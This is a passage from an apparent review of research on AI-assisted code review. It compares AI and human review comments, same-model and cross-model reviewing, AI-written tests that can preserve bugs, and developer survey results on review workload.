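People and AI also comment on different things. More than 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed code that other people had written, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly more complex on average, while adopted human suggestions made it slightly simpler. Zhong and colleagues could not tell which comments people had written with AI help, so the contrast may be less clear-cut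 than it looks.

AI comments reduce the burden of checking only if they save reviewers more time than they take to read. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close.

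### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is a particular risk when the same model writes and reviews the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent wrote and an AI tool reviewed, and the same product did both in 84% of them. But a product may use different models for writing and reviewing, and people may have reviewed the code as well.

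*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewing model then read each solution, without running it, and either kept it or replaced it with a corrected version. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

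| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions and broke 6 that had worked. Claude, reviewing the same solutions, repaired 26 and broke 5. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures, and GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working solutions. In this test, the reviewer's ability seemed to matter more than whether it had written the code. But the problems were short, self-contained and precisely described, so the writer and reviewer were less likely to share a misunderstanding than they would be with a vague request at work.

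Some evidence favours mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment could not show whether Claude overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

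Yang and colleagues also combined three reviews of each change. Three reviews by different models caught no more bugs in the first five findings than three by the same model. A company therefore can't assume that a second AI reviewer from another developer provides an independent check.

### Tests that AI writes for AI's code

A similar problem arises when an agent bases tests on the code, because it may take the code's behaviour as correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured how often this happens by having language models write tests for faulty code, then running the tests on both that code and a corrected version. On average, 3.84% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, so they would have helped keep the bug in place. Only 2.98% did the opposite and exposed the bug. The other 93% gave the same result on both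 versions.

Giving the model more information helps somewhat. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), language models wrote tests for model-written code. Even when the models were given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults, their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults.

Neither result shows whether a model writes worse tests for its own code than for another model's. To find out, researchers would need several models to write tests for the same set of faulty programs, including programs the models wrote themselves. The risk exists either way, because a reviewer who sees new code pass new tests may not realize that the tests were based on that code.

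### Better reviews, but no easier to keep up

In the Microsoft survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said it had made reviews faster, and 11% said slower. Yet respondents who saw more AI comments did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and those who had used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

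This could be true even if the tools save time, because people with more to review have more reason to use them. Suppose AI cuts the average review from 30 minutes to 20. A developer with 6 reviews a day doesn't use it and spends 3 hours on them. A colleague with 12 uses it and spends 4. She has more trouble keeping up, although AI saves her 2 hours a day. Newman and colleagues' interviews support this explanation. One developer had built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

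The favourable ratings are not proof of better reviews either, and many respondents had doubts of their own:

| Experience with AI review | Respondents who had it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI comments did not catch all the important problems | 54% |
| AI comments were too long or complicated | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

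A company could find out more by giving a review tool to randomly chosen developers with similar workloads. It would have to record how long they spend on reviews, including time checking the AI's comments, and how many faults turn up after merging.
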